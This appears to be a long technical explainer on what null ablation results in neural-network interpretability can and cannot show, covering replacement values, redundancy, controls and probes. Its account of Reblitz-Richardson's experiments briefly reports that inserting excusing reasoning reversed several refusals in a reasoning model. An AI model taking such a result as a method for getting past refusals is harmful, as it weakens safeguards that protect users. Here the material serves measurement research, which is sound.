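# What a null ablation result can and cannot tell us about model mechanisms

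## What does an ablation measure, and what counts as a null result?

Ablation is a method for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network do. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces one part's output with a value that carries no information about that input, and compares the outcome with that of an unmodified run. If the behaviour collapses, it depended on the part. Quite often, though, the network gives the same answer as before, which is a null result. The part may be irrelevant, or it may have contributed substantially in the unmodified run even though the network can produce the same answer without it.

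In machine learning, an "ablation study" can also mean training a new model without some ingredient. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) explains that removing a component from a finished model estimates how sensitive that model is to losing it, not how well a model could perform if it had learned without the component from the start. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, nearly always use "ablation" to mean removing a component from a finished model.

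### Streams, heads and scores

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position (place in the sequence). This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a communication channel shared by all components, in which any component's output can influence any later component, even many layers later, because the contributions add up.

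MLP layers and attention heads make most of the additions to the residual stream. An MLP layer works on one token position at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons. An attention head carries information from earlier positions to later ones. The model stores keys and values for each position in the KV cache, where they stay available to all later positions. The keys govern how much weight a head gives to a position, and the values are what the head copies from it. "Component" means anything a researcher can ablate: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, a direction in the residual stream, or a feature from a learned dictionary of such directions.

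After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier tokens. Suppose a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John hand an apple to somebody. The right continuation is "Mary", and the logit margin is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this margin as the metric in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, but they warn that no metric is perfect and that the choice of metric defines the task. If an ablation lowers the margin from 6 to 2, the model still scores "Mary" above "John", so an experimenter who only counts right answers would report a null result despite the large effect on the margin.

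### What goes in the component's place

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to replace that output with some other value. Researchers commonly choose among three replacements.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. The later layers were trained alongside the component's usual output, which may be far from zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation aggressive because zeroing even an irrelevant component can push relevant components in later layers into states that did not occur in training. Mean ablation instead substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, which preserves whatever the component writes on every input. The average can also be an unusual value. Mueller (2024), in *Missed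 Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relays an example in which the joint activations of two neurons lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, a point the neurons never occupy. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on some other input. This value does occur in practice, but it carries information about the wrong input.

The evidence on how much the choice of replacement matters is mixed. For the components that *Through the Looking Glass* identifies as carrying a prediction, all three replacements change the same predictions to within seven percentage points of each other. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation on the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical phenomenon. Across phenomena, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlate at 0.988 or higher in five models, at 0.766 in Gemma and at 0.541 in GPT-2.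 The high correlations in the five models are weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because mean activations in those models are almost exactly zero and the two methods therefore substitute nearly the same values. The methods diverge in GPT-2, where the means often differ from zero.

A starker case comes from *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), which ablates a "broadcast", a signal that a receiving part of a language model reads in addition to its own memory. On questions that require composition, every ablation method reduces the number of correct answers by 205 to 293 in every run. On what the paper calls local questions, zero and mean ablation change the number by between −14 and +17, which looks like a null result, while resample ablation reduces it by 8 to 76. The resample result doesn't necessarily mean that the model normally uses the broadcast for local questions, because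 a broadcast taken from another input may disrupt a receiver that would have worked fine without one.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tries to remove this kind of artefact by searching for the constant that hurts performance least. By construction, no zero, mean or resample ablation can show a smaller loss than that constant does. This is modestly reassuring about null results, because if zero-ablating a component doesn't hurt performance on average, replacing it with the optimal constant wouldn't have either. Harsh replacements mostly cast doubt on claims that a component *does* matter. The risk of misreading a null result comes instead from what the rest of the network does once the component is gone.

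### Total effect and direct effect

Let M be the metric, for example the logit margin. The total effect of a component c is

total effect(c) = M(intact run) − M(run with c ablated),

where every later component reacts freely to the change. A positive value means that the component was helping. Mueller calls the same kind of quantity an "indirect effect", following the vocabulary of mediation analysis, where the path of interest leads from the input *through* the component to the output. Researchers usually average it over many inputs, and an average can hide a good deal: a head that adds 2 to the margin on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average total effect of zero.

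The direct effect is what a component's output adds to the answer score without passing through later components. It exists as a separate quantity because the final residual stream is a sum. Write o(k) for the output of component k, and w for the direction in the final stream that the model converts into the logit margin (treating the rescaling step just before the logits as fixed). The margin is then w · o(k) summed over all components, plus a term for the initial encoding of the token, and the direct effect of c is simply w · o(c). A researcher can read it off the intact run without ablating anything. If o′(k) is the output of component k after zero ablation of c, subtracting one run from the other gives

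total effect(c) = direct effect(c) + the sum, over all later components k, of w · (o(k) − o′(k)).

The direct and total effects of an ablation differ by the response of everything downstream, so either can be zero when the other is not. A head whose output no logit depends on directly has a direct effect of zero, but its total effect is large if a later MLP layer turns that output into the answer. A head with a direct effect of 2 has a total effect of zero if the later components together contribute 2 more in the ablated run than in the intact one. A paper that reports "no effect" therefore has to specify whether it means the direct or the total effect.

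### Four things a null can be taken to show

From the same null result a researcher might conclude any of the following:

1. The experiment detected no change.
2. The total effect is small.
3. The component is not necessary for the behaviour.
4. The component does not participate in the computation.

Each claim goes further than the one before it. Saying that the experiment detected no change describes only the experiment. With a noisy metric and twenty prompts, this will be true of almost any component, so a large effect can go undetected. How much data would be enough is a separate statistical question. Saying that the total effect is small means that the model's true average effect is close to zero for this metric, this replacement value and this range of inputs.

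A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the component is removed. A small average effect does not show that a component is unnecessary, because the model may need it to answer correctly on a tenth of the prompts and answer wrongly because of it on another tenth. Testing one replacement value is not enough either, since the behaviour may survive when the component's output is set to zero but fail with most other values. Li and Subramani measure necessity by taking the accuracy left after ablating a random set of components of the same size and type, subtracting the accuracy left after ablating the components of interest, and dividing the difference by the intact model's accuracy. On a Boolean logic task, they found sets of heads and MLP layers that recurred from prompt to prompt but scored low. A low score means that ablating the chosen components reduced accuracy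 about as much as ablating random ones, so the model may still have needed them.

Participation concerns whether the component carried part of the computation in the intact run, and leaves open what would have happened without it. A building with two lifts can do without the left one even if people ride in it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) notes that activation statistics "measure use, not necessity". Ablation tests necessity, though researchers often want it to test use.

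The inferences are mostly safe in the other direction. If a component takes no part in the computation, it is not necessary for it, its total effect should be small, and a fair experiment should seldom detect a change. These inferences can fail if the replacement value itself does damage, as when a zero disrupts later layers. They can also fail if the four claims concern different scores, because a component can be unnecessary for getting the answer right and still account for most of the margin.

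Mueller gives an example of features that take part in a computation but are missed when features are scored by their effect on the final output. Marks and colleagues had earlier traced how Pythia-70M, a small language model, predicts "4" after a list with items 1, 2 and 3. They used features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. One feature in the fourth layer promoted the next item of a sequence, but their diagram showed nothing feeding into it, because they had scored everything by its effect on the final logits. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's own activation as the metric and found a chain of features feeding into it: features in the earliest layer for particular numbers, then features for sequences of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. This is only one case, and Mueller labeled the features by hand.

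### Two heads and one reader

A toy example shows how a component can participate in a computation without being necessary for it. Two attention heads, A and B, each write the correct answer into the residual stream with strength 3. A later MLP layer outputs the answer score, min(3, a + b), where a and b are the strengths from the two heads. In the intact model, the heads' strengths sum to 6 and the score is 3. Removing either head alone lowers the sum to 3 but leaves the score at 3, while removing both lowers the score to 0. Each head therefore has a total effect of zero (and a direct effect of zero, since only the MLP layer's output counts towards the score), although together they supply the whole answer.

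Now change one thing. Let B write only when A is silent. Call this the standby version, and the original the shared version.

| Heads ablated | Shared version: a, b | Score | Standby version: a, b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| A | 0, 3 | 3 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| B | 3, 0 | 3 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two columns of scores are identical, so no combination of ablations can distinguish the two versions from the answer alone. The versions differ in which heads contribute to the intact run. In the shared version both heads participate, so the null result from ablating either one alone is misleading. In the standby version A does everything in the intact run and B does nothing, so the same null result correctly suggests that B does not participate but wrongly suggests the same of A. Ablating both heads shows that the pair is necessary, but not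 how much each head contributes. Finding that out requires checking whether b is 3 or 0 in the first row.

Inexact saturation can still hide part of each head's effect. If the reader's ceiling were 4, removing one head would cause a drop of 1 and removing both would cause a drop of 4, so the single effects would be visible but would add up to only half the joint effect. With no ceiling, removing either head would cause a drop of 3 and removing both would cause a drop of 6, so the effects would be additive. In 2024, Mueller thought the additive case was the usual one and acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated the shared version in a large language model. The standby version already had examples in real backup heads.

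*Explicit Fuzzy Logic* has since measured something in between, in a language model whose MLP layers each contain a block of units built for Boolean logic. Removing the block from the first layer alone raises the loss by a severe 2.23 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss), while removing any single block from the deeper layers has little effect. But removing all the blocks together raises the loss by 5.16 nats, compared with about 3.5 for the single removals added up. Over the course of training, however, ablating the same number of ordinary units, chosen at random, became almost as damaging. Most of the growth in the joint effect therefore seems to reflect a general tendency of trained layers to depend on one another, rather than anything particular to these blocks.

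### Overdetermination and preemption

Two causes overdetermine an effect when both act and each would have sufficed. One cause preempts another when it acts and thereby keeps the other from acting. Philosophers of causation have argued over both cases for decades. Both defeat the ordinary "but for" test, as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates with a loan applicant whom a lender rejects for her gender before anyone checks her credit. The credit check would also have led to a rejection, so she would still be denied the loan if only one of the two facts were different. Mueller brought the two notions into interpretability, arguing that methods which ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes.

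A single ablation is a "but for" test. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define an actual cause in a way that handles redundancy. The cause and the outcome must both have occurred, changing the cause must undo the outcome under some setting of the other variables, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous. The second condition alone would admit far too many causes, so they also require that the outcome persist under the altered setting when the cause is left in place, even after any of the variables along the causal path are restored to their actual values.

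In their example of two arsonists, each drops a match in a dry forest that either match alone could burn down. If we suppose that one match was never dropped, the fire depends on the other, so each match is a cause. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. The shattering depends on Billy's throw only if we suppose that Suzy never threw. But if we also keep the fact that Billy's rock never struck an intact bottle, the bottle stays whole, so his throw fails the test. Suzy's throw passes, even though the bottle would have shattered without it.

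The same test can be run as an experiment on the two heads. This means ablating A while holding B's output at the value it had in the intact run. In the shared version, that value is 3 and the score stays at 3, so B qualifies as a cause. In the standby version, it is 0 and the score drops to 0, so B was not contributing. Halpern and Pearl insist that telling a preempting cause from a preempted one requires a variable whose value differs between the two stories. In a court, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. Interpretability researchers are better placed than courts because they can inspect every intermediate activation, provided they think to look at the right one.

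Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* goes further and argues that the word "cause" covers two relations. An effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened otherwise. A cause produces an effect if it helps to bring it about. Dependence corresponds to necessity, and production comes close to participation. Hall also argues that a finer metric won't always expose a redundant cause. In his example, Billy has a "smart" rock with sensors and a motor, programmed to step in if Suzy's throw deviates at all and shatter the bottle at exactly the same time and in the same way. Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, but neither the time nor the manner of the breaking depends on her. Similarly, replacing accuracy with the logit margin helps expose redundancy in a network only when the backup compensates imperfectly.

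An effect can also depend on something that does not help produce it. In Hall's example, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy who would have shot down a distant bomber. The bombing depends on the pilot, who has no direct part in it. Similarly, a model's answer would depend on a head that inhibits a component suppressing that answer. Such heads cause less trouble for interpreting null results, because ablating them does change the output.

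### Knockouts that leave no trace

Geneticists met this inference problem when they became able to disable genes one by one and many of the resulting organisms looked normal. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, cite a finding that only 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory. But Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, pooled about 14,500 screens of yeast deletion strains and found a strong effect for virtually every gene in at least one screen, although the median gene showed one in only 0.6% of screens. In other cases the organism compensates, and the result can depend on how the gene is disabled. Zebrafish with a disabling mutation in the gene *egfl7* have no obvious defect, whereas fish in which researchers block production of its protein develop faulty blood vessels, because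 only the mutants increase the activity of related genes. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, trace this kind of compensation to the decay of the faulty gene's messenger RNA, not to the missing protein. Deleting the gene so that the cell makes none of its messenger RNA does not trigger this compensation, and does more harm. Tautz, Pallares and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mendel*, still consider the missing effects of many knockouts a largely unresolved problem. The parallel with networks is limited because a fish can adjust throughout its development, while an ablated model has fixed weights and a single forward pass (one run from input to output), so anything that compensates must already be in place.

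A researcher has to rule out several other explanations before a null result can count against a component's participation. The intervention may have failed, or the measurement may have been saturated. Copies of the information may have survived the ablation, or the model may have already stored the information at other token positions. Other components may have compensated for the ablated one. If the researcher ablated features from a dictionary, the effect may run through the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out. There may also be too little data to detect an effect.

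## Did the intervention work, and could the measurement have changed?

A null result is evidence about a component only if the ablation removed that component's contribution and the metric could have changed as a result. Either condition can fail unnoticed, because the code still runs and returns a plausible number. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports both failures in one audit of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

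### Where the zero goes

Huang was checking existing software that was meant to remove a head by zeroing a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output, but no slice of that output belongs to any one head. Inside the layer, the heads' outputs sit side by side in one long vector. The layer multiplies this vector by a matrix, the output projection, before anything reaches the residual stream, and each channel of the result can draw on every head. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) shows that this multiplication is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the results. Zeroing a head's slice before the projection therefore removes exactly that head's term from the sum.

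Suppose a layer has two heads that output 3 and 1, and a projection that writes their sum to one channel and their difference to another. The intact layer outputs (4, 2). Removing the first head by setting its output to 0 gives (1, −1), but zeroing the first output channel gives (0, 2), which deletes half of what each head wrote. In GPT-2 small, a head-sized slice covers only a twelfth of the output channels. If a head writes evenly across them, zeroing that slice would leave eleven twelfths of its contribution, so the "ablation" could easily look like a null result.

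Huang compared the two placements on a copying task, in which the model is given four random words, then the first three again, and should predict the fourth. The metric was the log-probability of that fourth word. Across all 144 heads, the effects of the misplaced and correct zeros had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap. A null result from the misplaced zero is therefore practically no evidence about the head it was meant to test.

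The faulty code changed the model's logits, so a researcher who only checked whether the output changed would have missed the error. Huang's corrected code includes tests that run before any experiment. The tests confirm that the ablation zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input and leaves every other channel unchanged, and that switching it off restores the exact original output.

Researchers who ablate inputs can make the same kind of mistake. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes an ablation meant to destroy the links between where a program defines a value and where it uses it. The edit was a consistent one-to-one substitution, so it preserved every link. A full draft had already reported a result based on this ablation when measuring how many links survived exposed the mistake. The repaired ablation supported one of the draft's claims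 and overturned another.

Code that is correct for one architecture can also be wrong for another. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added up what the components of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct wrote along one direction of the residual stream and got 3.05 times the actual amount. The calculation had left out a step in which this model rescales each layer's output before adding it to the stream. Including that step brought the ratio to 0.9999. An earlier safeguard had missed the error because it rejected only totals that were too low. Anyone who measures components' direct effects can make the same comparison between their sum and the actual total.

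### Scores that cannot move

GPT-2 small answered 0.0% of Huang's addition problems correctly. Accuracy cannot fall below that, so ablating any or all of the model's components would produce a null result on this metric. The model scored 99.5% on the copying task, where accuracy can fall, but only if an ablation makes the model rank another word above the correct one.

Log-probability can still change on both tasks. It averaged −7.44 nats on addition and −0.83 on copying. On the copying task, ablating one of the five most influential heads lowered it by an average of 0.412 nats. This is equivalent to cutting the probability of the right word by about a third, which can leave accuracy unchanged.

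A saturated outcome can produce noisy results instead of a flat zero. Reblitz-Richardson transplanted activations between paired versions of a request in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how far the model's internal signal for refusing moved. The changes were large and erratic, with a median near zero, as if the method were broken. But the same transplant shifted the model's moral judgement of the request consistently in one direction, so the intervention worked. The refusal signal had little room to move because the model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful versions. Measuring a second outcome that the intervention ought to affect is a simple way to tell a failed intervention from a saturated metric.

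Reblitz-Richardson encountered another ceiling effect with GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in text before it answers. Inserting reasoning that excused a harmful request reversed none of seven refusals. A later series with progressively stronger excuses reversed six of ten, and five of ten when repeated. These samples are tiny, but they show that the original zero was not evidence that the model's decision to refuse was fixed.

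### Compared with what?

An effect of 0.05 nats is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of ablating an arbitrary head. Huang selected the top five heads on half of the copying examples, measured their effects on the other half, and compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. The random sets averaged 0.029 nats and the same-layer sets 0.051. None reached the selected heads' 0.412 (p = 0.001). Ninety percent of the random sets averaged between −0.033 and 0.113 nats, so an average of 0.05 would have been ordinary. A set with an ordinary effect could still matter, though, since the random heads may also contribute to copying.

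Huang also tested whether the five heads mattered specifically for copying, by subtracting each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The selected heads averaged 0.139 nats, against 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). Huang then reran the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, having committed in advance to report the result either way. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. On DistilGPT2, however, the heads passed the test, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). The GPT-2 result is a little hard to interpret because the model cannot do the comparison task at all, so a loss of log-probability there may not mean much.

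Ablations can also lack specificity in models other than GPT-2. Li and Subramani found that ablating the heads and MLP layers identified for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those identified for other tasks. The gap was 5.4 points when they used another method to identify the components. They reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

A matched control also has to change the model by as much as the intervention it is compared with. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), the edits to one set of random directions were about 1.9 times as large as the edit to the direction of interest, even though the design had matched the two statistically. An oversized control like this can make a real effect look like a null result. In other comparisons, the control edits were less than half as large as the edit being tested, which can make a trivial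 effect look impressive.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) avoids this problem by reusing the ablation itself. It takes the exact change that mean ablation makes to a block's output (here, a block is one information-mixing layer of an image classifier), shuffles the channels of that change, and applies the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but is no longer related to what the block computed. In MambaVision-T, it hurt accuracy about as much as the real ablation did. Averaged over blocks, the difference lay between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In two other image models, real ablations hurt accuracy more than their shuffled counterparts, by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points, so the test can detect a difference.

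That comparison makes MambaVision's blocks look more interchangeable than they are. Ablating one block lowers accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. When Kousar and Zia measured the difference as a share of the accuracy loss, the blocks' content accounted for about as large a share as in Swin-T, the model with the 1.0-point result.

### What the replacement leaves standing

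A neuron's activation is the sum of m, its average over some set of reference inputs, and d, its departure from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, mean ablation removes only d, and resample ablation roughly keeps m but replaces d with the departure on some other input. If the neuron's contribution comes mostly from m, mean and resample ablation barely change it.

Yavuz (2026) found almost exactly this case in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* The experiment tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on two-choice questions about countries' capitals. Yavuz picked 12 neurons for their effect under zero ablation. Zeroing them lowered the logit margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the activations of the same 12 neurons with their values from other capital questions, or with the average of those values,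 also had almost no effect. The neurons' activations typically had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed from their average by 0.12, so mean ablation changed them by about 5%, while zero ablation removed them entirely.

The resampling result is good evidence that these neurons don't carry information about which country the question is about, but it is no evidence that the model can do without them. They supply a nearly constant signal, and the answer gets worse without it. It is uncertain how much of the 27% comes from losing that signal, because setting the neurons to zero may also have disrupted later layers.

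In a second study, on questions that need two steps of recall, Yavuz found that the two methods agreed. For neurons selected by zero ablation in Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing reduced the margin by 1.31 times its original size and resampling by 1.37 times, so either was typically enough to make the wrong answer score higher than the right one. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar agreement between zeroing and mean ablation for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the heads cut performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6%, and mean ablation cut it by 36.3%.

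What the mean preserves depends on the reference inputs. If every reference prompt asks for a capital, the mean still contains the part of the neuron's output that marks a question about capitals. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* averaged over grammatical sentences only, so anything the units output for grammatical sentences in general would remain after the ablation. Mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but ablating random units the same way lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop evidently had little to do with which units were selected.

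### Positive controls

A positive control is an intervention that should have an effect, run to confirm that the method can detect one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives an example using 116 prompts that the language model Minerva-7B answered truthfully. If ablating the direction for a particular word removes that word, then ablating the direction for the correct answer should make the answer disappear. It did so on 99 of the prompts, while ablating a random direction of equal size did so on 3. The paper treats this result only as a test of the procedure. If the answers had remained, none of its other ablations would have been interpretable.

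Reblitz-Richardson describes a positive control that failed. The measurement was a projection rather than an ablation, but the same reasoning applies. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to find out whether directions of interest in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, such as the one for refusing a request, lie within a three-dimensional space of directions associated with moral content. The score is the share of a direction's length that lies in that space. A low score would suggest that refusal has little to do with the model's representation of morality.

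As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out each moral direction in turn and projected it onto the space spanned by the others. At the last token position before the model's reply, the held-out directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile (0.557) for random directions drawn to resemble the model's activations. Because the test did not distinguish known moral directions from random ones at this position, a low score for refusal there would have been uninformative.

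The cause seems to be that activations there effectively vary along only about 15 dimensions, compared with 40 or more at the tokens of the request. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, any three-dimensional subspace captures on average 3/14.7 of a random direction's squared length, or √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45 of its length, which is already as high as the control. Reblitz-Richardson therefore declared the position invalid for this test instead of reporting that it lacked moral content.

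A positive control can also be too easy to detect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ablated sparse-autoencoder features in small Pythia language models to test whether a feature associated with a concept affects the prediction of that concept more than other predictions. Its positive controls were directions built from the gradient of the concept's own logit. The test detected 90% of them in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, ablating them often had the wrong relative effect, so they could not show that the test worked in that model.

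A test that detects 90% of gradient directions could still miss a weaker feature, because a gradient direction is close to the strongest target one could construct for a given word. The minimum detectable effect addresses that problem. Across both models, ablation supported 45% of the features tested. Activating a feature where it is normally inactive supported 65%, so some features that would have been rejected based on ablation alone do influence the concept when switched on.

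### Was the ablation live?

Researchers sometimes want a null result, typically when they remove a random direction as a control, but code that silently does nothing would also produce one. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, shows how to rule this out. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct responds to some mildly objectionable requests with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Jalal-Kamali found a direction v that predicts this behaviour and removed it from the residual stream h at all 80 layers by replacing h with h − (h · v)v, where v has length 1. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 responses to 9, whereas removing a random direction left them at 19.

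The random ablation altered the text of 42 of the 50 responses, so it affected the model's output without removing the behaviour. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the halves of the data used to find and test the direction, the random ablation altered 44 of 50 responses and left the behaviour count at 23, while ablating the fitted direction cut it to 5.

A change in the output text is a sensitive sign that an ablation took effect, because one different token can change all the text after it. But the text can also change when the ablation removes the wrong thing, as it did with Huang's misplaced zero. Reading the activation back after the ablation is a more exact test. In Jalal-Kamali's procedure, the activation's remaining component along the ablated direction v must be zero up to rounding error.

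It also helps to run the same code with an edit that changes nothing, in case the code itself disturbs the model. Kousar and Zia did this and got identical predictions and almost identical probabilities. One can also weaken an ablation in steps and check whether the model's response changes with it, though this is more useful for studying compensation.

### Gradient estimates that miss real effects

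Many reported nulls come from estimates of ablation effects rather than from actual ablations. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a 1,024-token prompt, and resample-ablating each one takes a separate forward pass. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For each component, it multiplies the change in activation that the ablation would make by the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric responds to very small changes in that activation. Kramár and colleagues found two ways this produces false nulls.

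A gradient-based estimate of an ablation's effect can be close to zero even when the true effect isn't. This can happen when attention is saturated. If only one key changes, its attention weight follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is almost flat at x = 8, where the weight is 0.9997. An ablation that moves x to −8 reduces the weight almost to zero, but the gradient predicts a drop of only about 0.005. It can also happen when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the metric directly and subtracts 1.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. Overestimating the indirect part by 11% brings the estimated total to about zero.

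Kramár and colleagues corrected the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly, then applying the gradient. To address cancellation, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They also proposed patching random subsets of the components that rank low in the estimates, which puts a statistical upper limit on any effects missing from the estimates.

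In other cases the gradient correctly predicts that an ablation will have no effect, but both results wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use the ablated component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that splits its attention equally between two positions holding the same value. Suppressing either attention score shifts all the weight to the other position, so the head's output stays the same. The gradient for each score is also zero, even though the head was reading from both positions.

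Later work suggests that fixing the attention step alone is not enough. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, which the curvature at the component itself hardly predicts (a correlation of 0.04). They add a second-order term that accounts for this response, and with several small steps it reduces the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They also use the size of that term relative to the original estimate to flag unreliable scores, and automatically flag any estimate of exactly zero.

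*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching, an approximation, with real patching for individual heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.983, and 95% of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60, so attribution patching is good at finding heads with large effects but much less reliable at ranking all the heads. A researcher has to ablate a head to claim that it has no effect.

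## Did the ablation remove the information or only one copy of it?

Researchers often ask whether a model uses a piece of information, such as the number of brackets still open at some point in a text. That information may not sit in a single head or layer, so they look for a direction in the residual stream. They record the activations at one layer for many inputs, label each activation with the correct value, and train a probe to predict the label. A linear probe for a yes-or-no variable takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. The weights, scaled to length 1, give the probe direction w.

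Ablating that direction, as Jalal-Kamali did with the one for clarifying questions, means replacing each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

The dot product h · w measures how far h extends along w, and the formula subtracts that much. Because h′ · w is zero for every input, the original probe gives the same answer every time. The model continues its forward pass from h′, and if it still does the task, researchers usually conclude that it does not use the variable.

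*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) concludes that models trained on sequences of brackets use only the top of the stack, meaning the latest bracket still open. Probes could identify this bracket, and could also read the depth and distance of brackets in the nested structure. Ablating the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, whereas blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket made performance collapse. The paper's conclusion requires the ablation to have made depth and distance unreadable, but the ablation formula guarantees only that the original probes fail.

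### Refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests this premise by training a new probe from scratch on the ablated activations. The experiments use three tasks in which a model reports something it has to track as it reads: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (Parity), the combined result of a series of rearrangements of three objects (a permutation task), or how deeply nested the current bracket is (Dyck).

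Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer model on each task, four times each: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a design that carries a running memory along the sequence instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks. Jiang also fine-tuned small pretrained language models, including Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. In every case the probe targets the variable that the model has learned to output, so the model must compute it somewhere. This makes the tasks a good test of the method, because a null result cannot mean that the model ignores the variable.

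The refitted probes worked as well as the originals. In the first layer of the Dyck transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation. In the last layer of Mamba on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 in 58 of the 60 small models. Both exceptions were Mamba models on Parity, and accuracy fell substantially in only one of them. A probe for a variable with more than two values has several directions, and the variable remained readable even when Jiang deleted all of them.

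Deleting one direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third on Dyck and by between 0.0% and 4.9% on Parity and the permutation task, although an appendix lists losses of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity models without explaining the discrepancy. Jiang argues that none of these losses show whether a model needed the variable, since the variable was still there. The large losses do support the narrower claim that the models depended on those particular probe directions, because deleting random directions along which the activations varied about as much reduced accuracy by at most 0.4%.

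### Two copies of one variable

Jiang explains the result with an activation that has only two coordinates. Let y be the variable, with value +1 or −1, and suppose the model writes it twice, so that h = (y, y). If the probe happens to use the first coordinate, then w = (1, 0) and the ablation gives

h′ = (y, y) − y(1, 0) = (0, y).

The original probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without loss. The task collapses if the later layers read the first coordinate, even though the activation still contains y, and survives if they read the second, even though the model cannot do it without y. Jiang observed both patterns, collapse on Dyck and survival on Parity, but does not claim that the real models are wired like the example.

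The later layers could also read both coordinates, for example by taking the sign of their sum. Deleting one copy then halves the signal without changing the answer, much like removing one of the two heads that fed the same component.

Sometimes the ablation hardly changes the activation. Before training a probe, researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale divides them by the standard deviation again, which inflates the weights of coordinates that barely vary. In the pretrained Mamba on Parity, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but because the deletion changed so little, this result is not evidence about what the model uses. Jiang disregards single-direction results unless the variance along the probe direction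 is at least three times that along a random direction.

### Erasing every direction a linear probe can find

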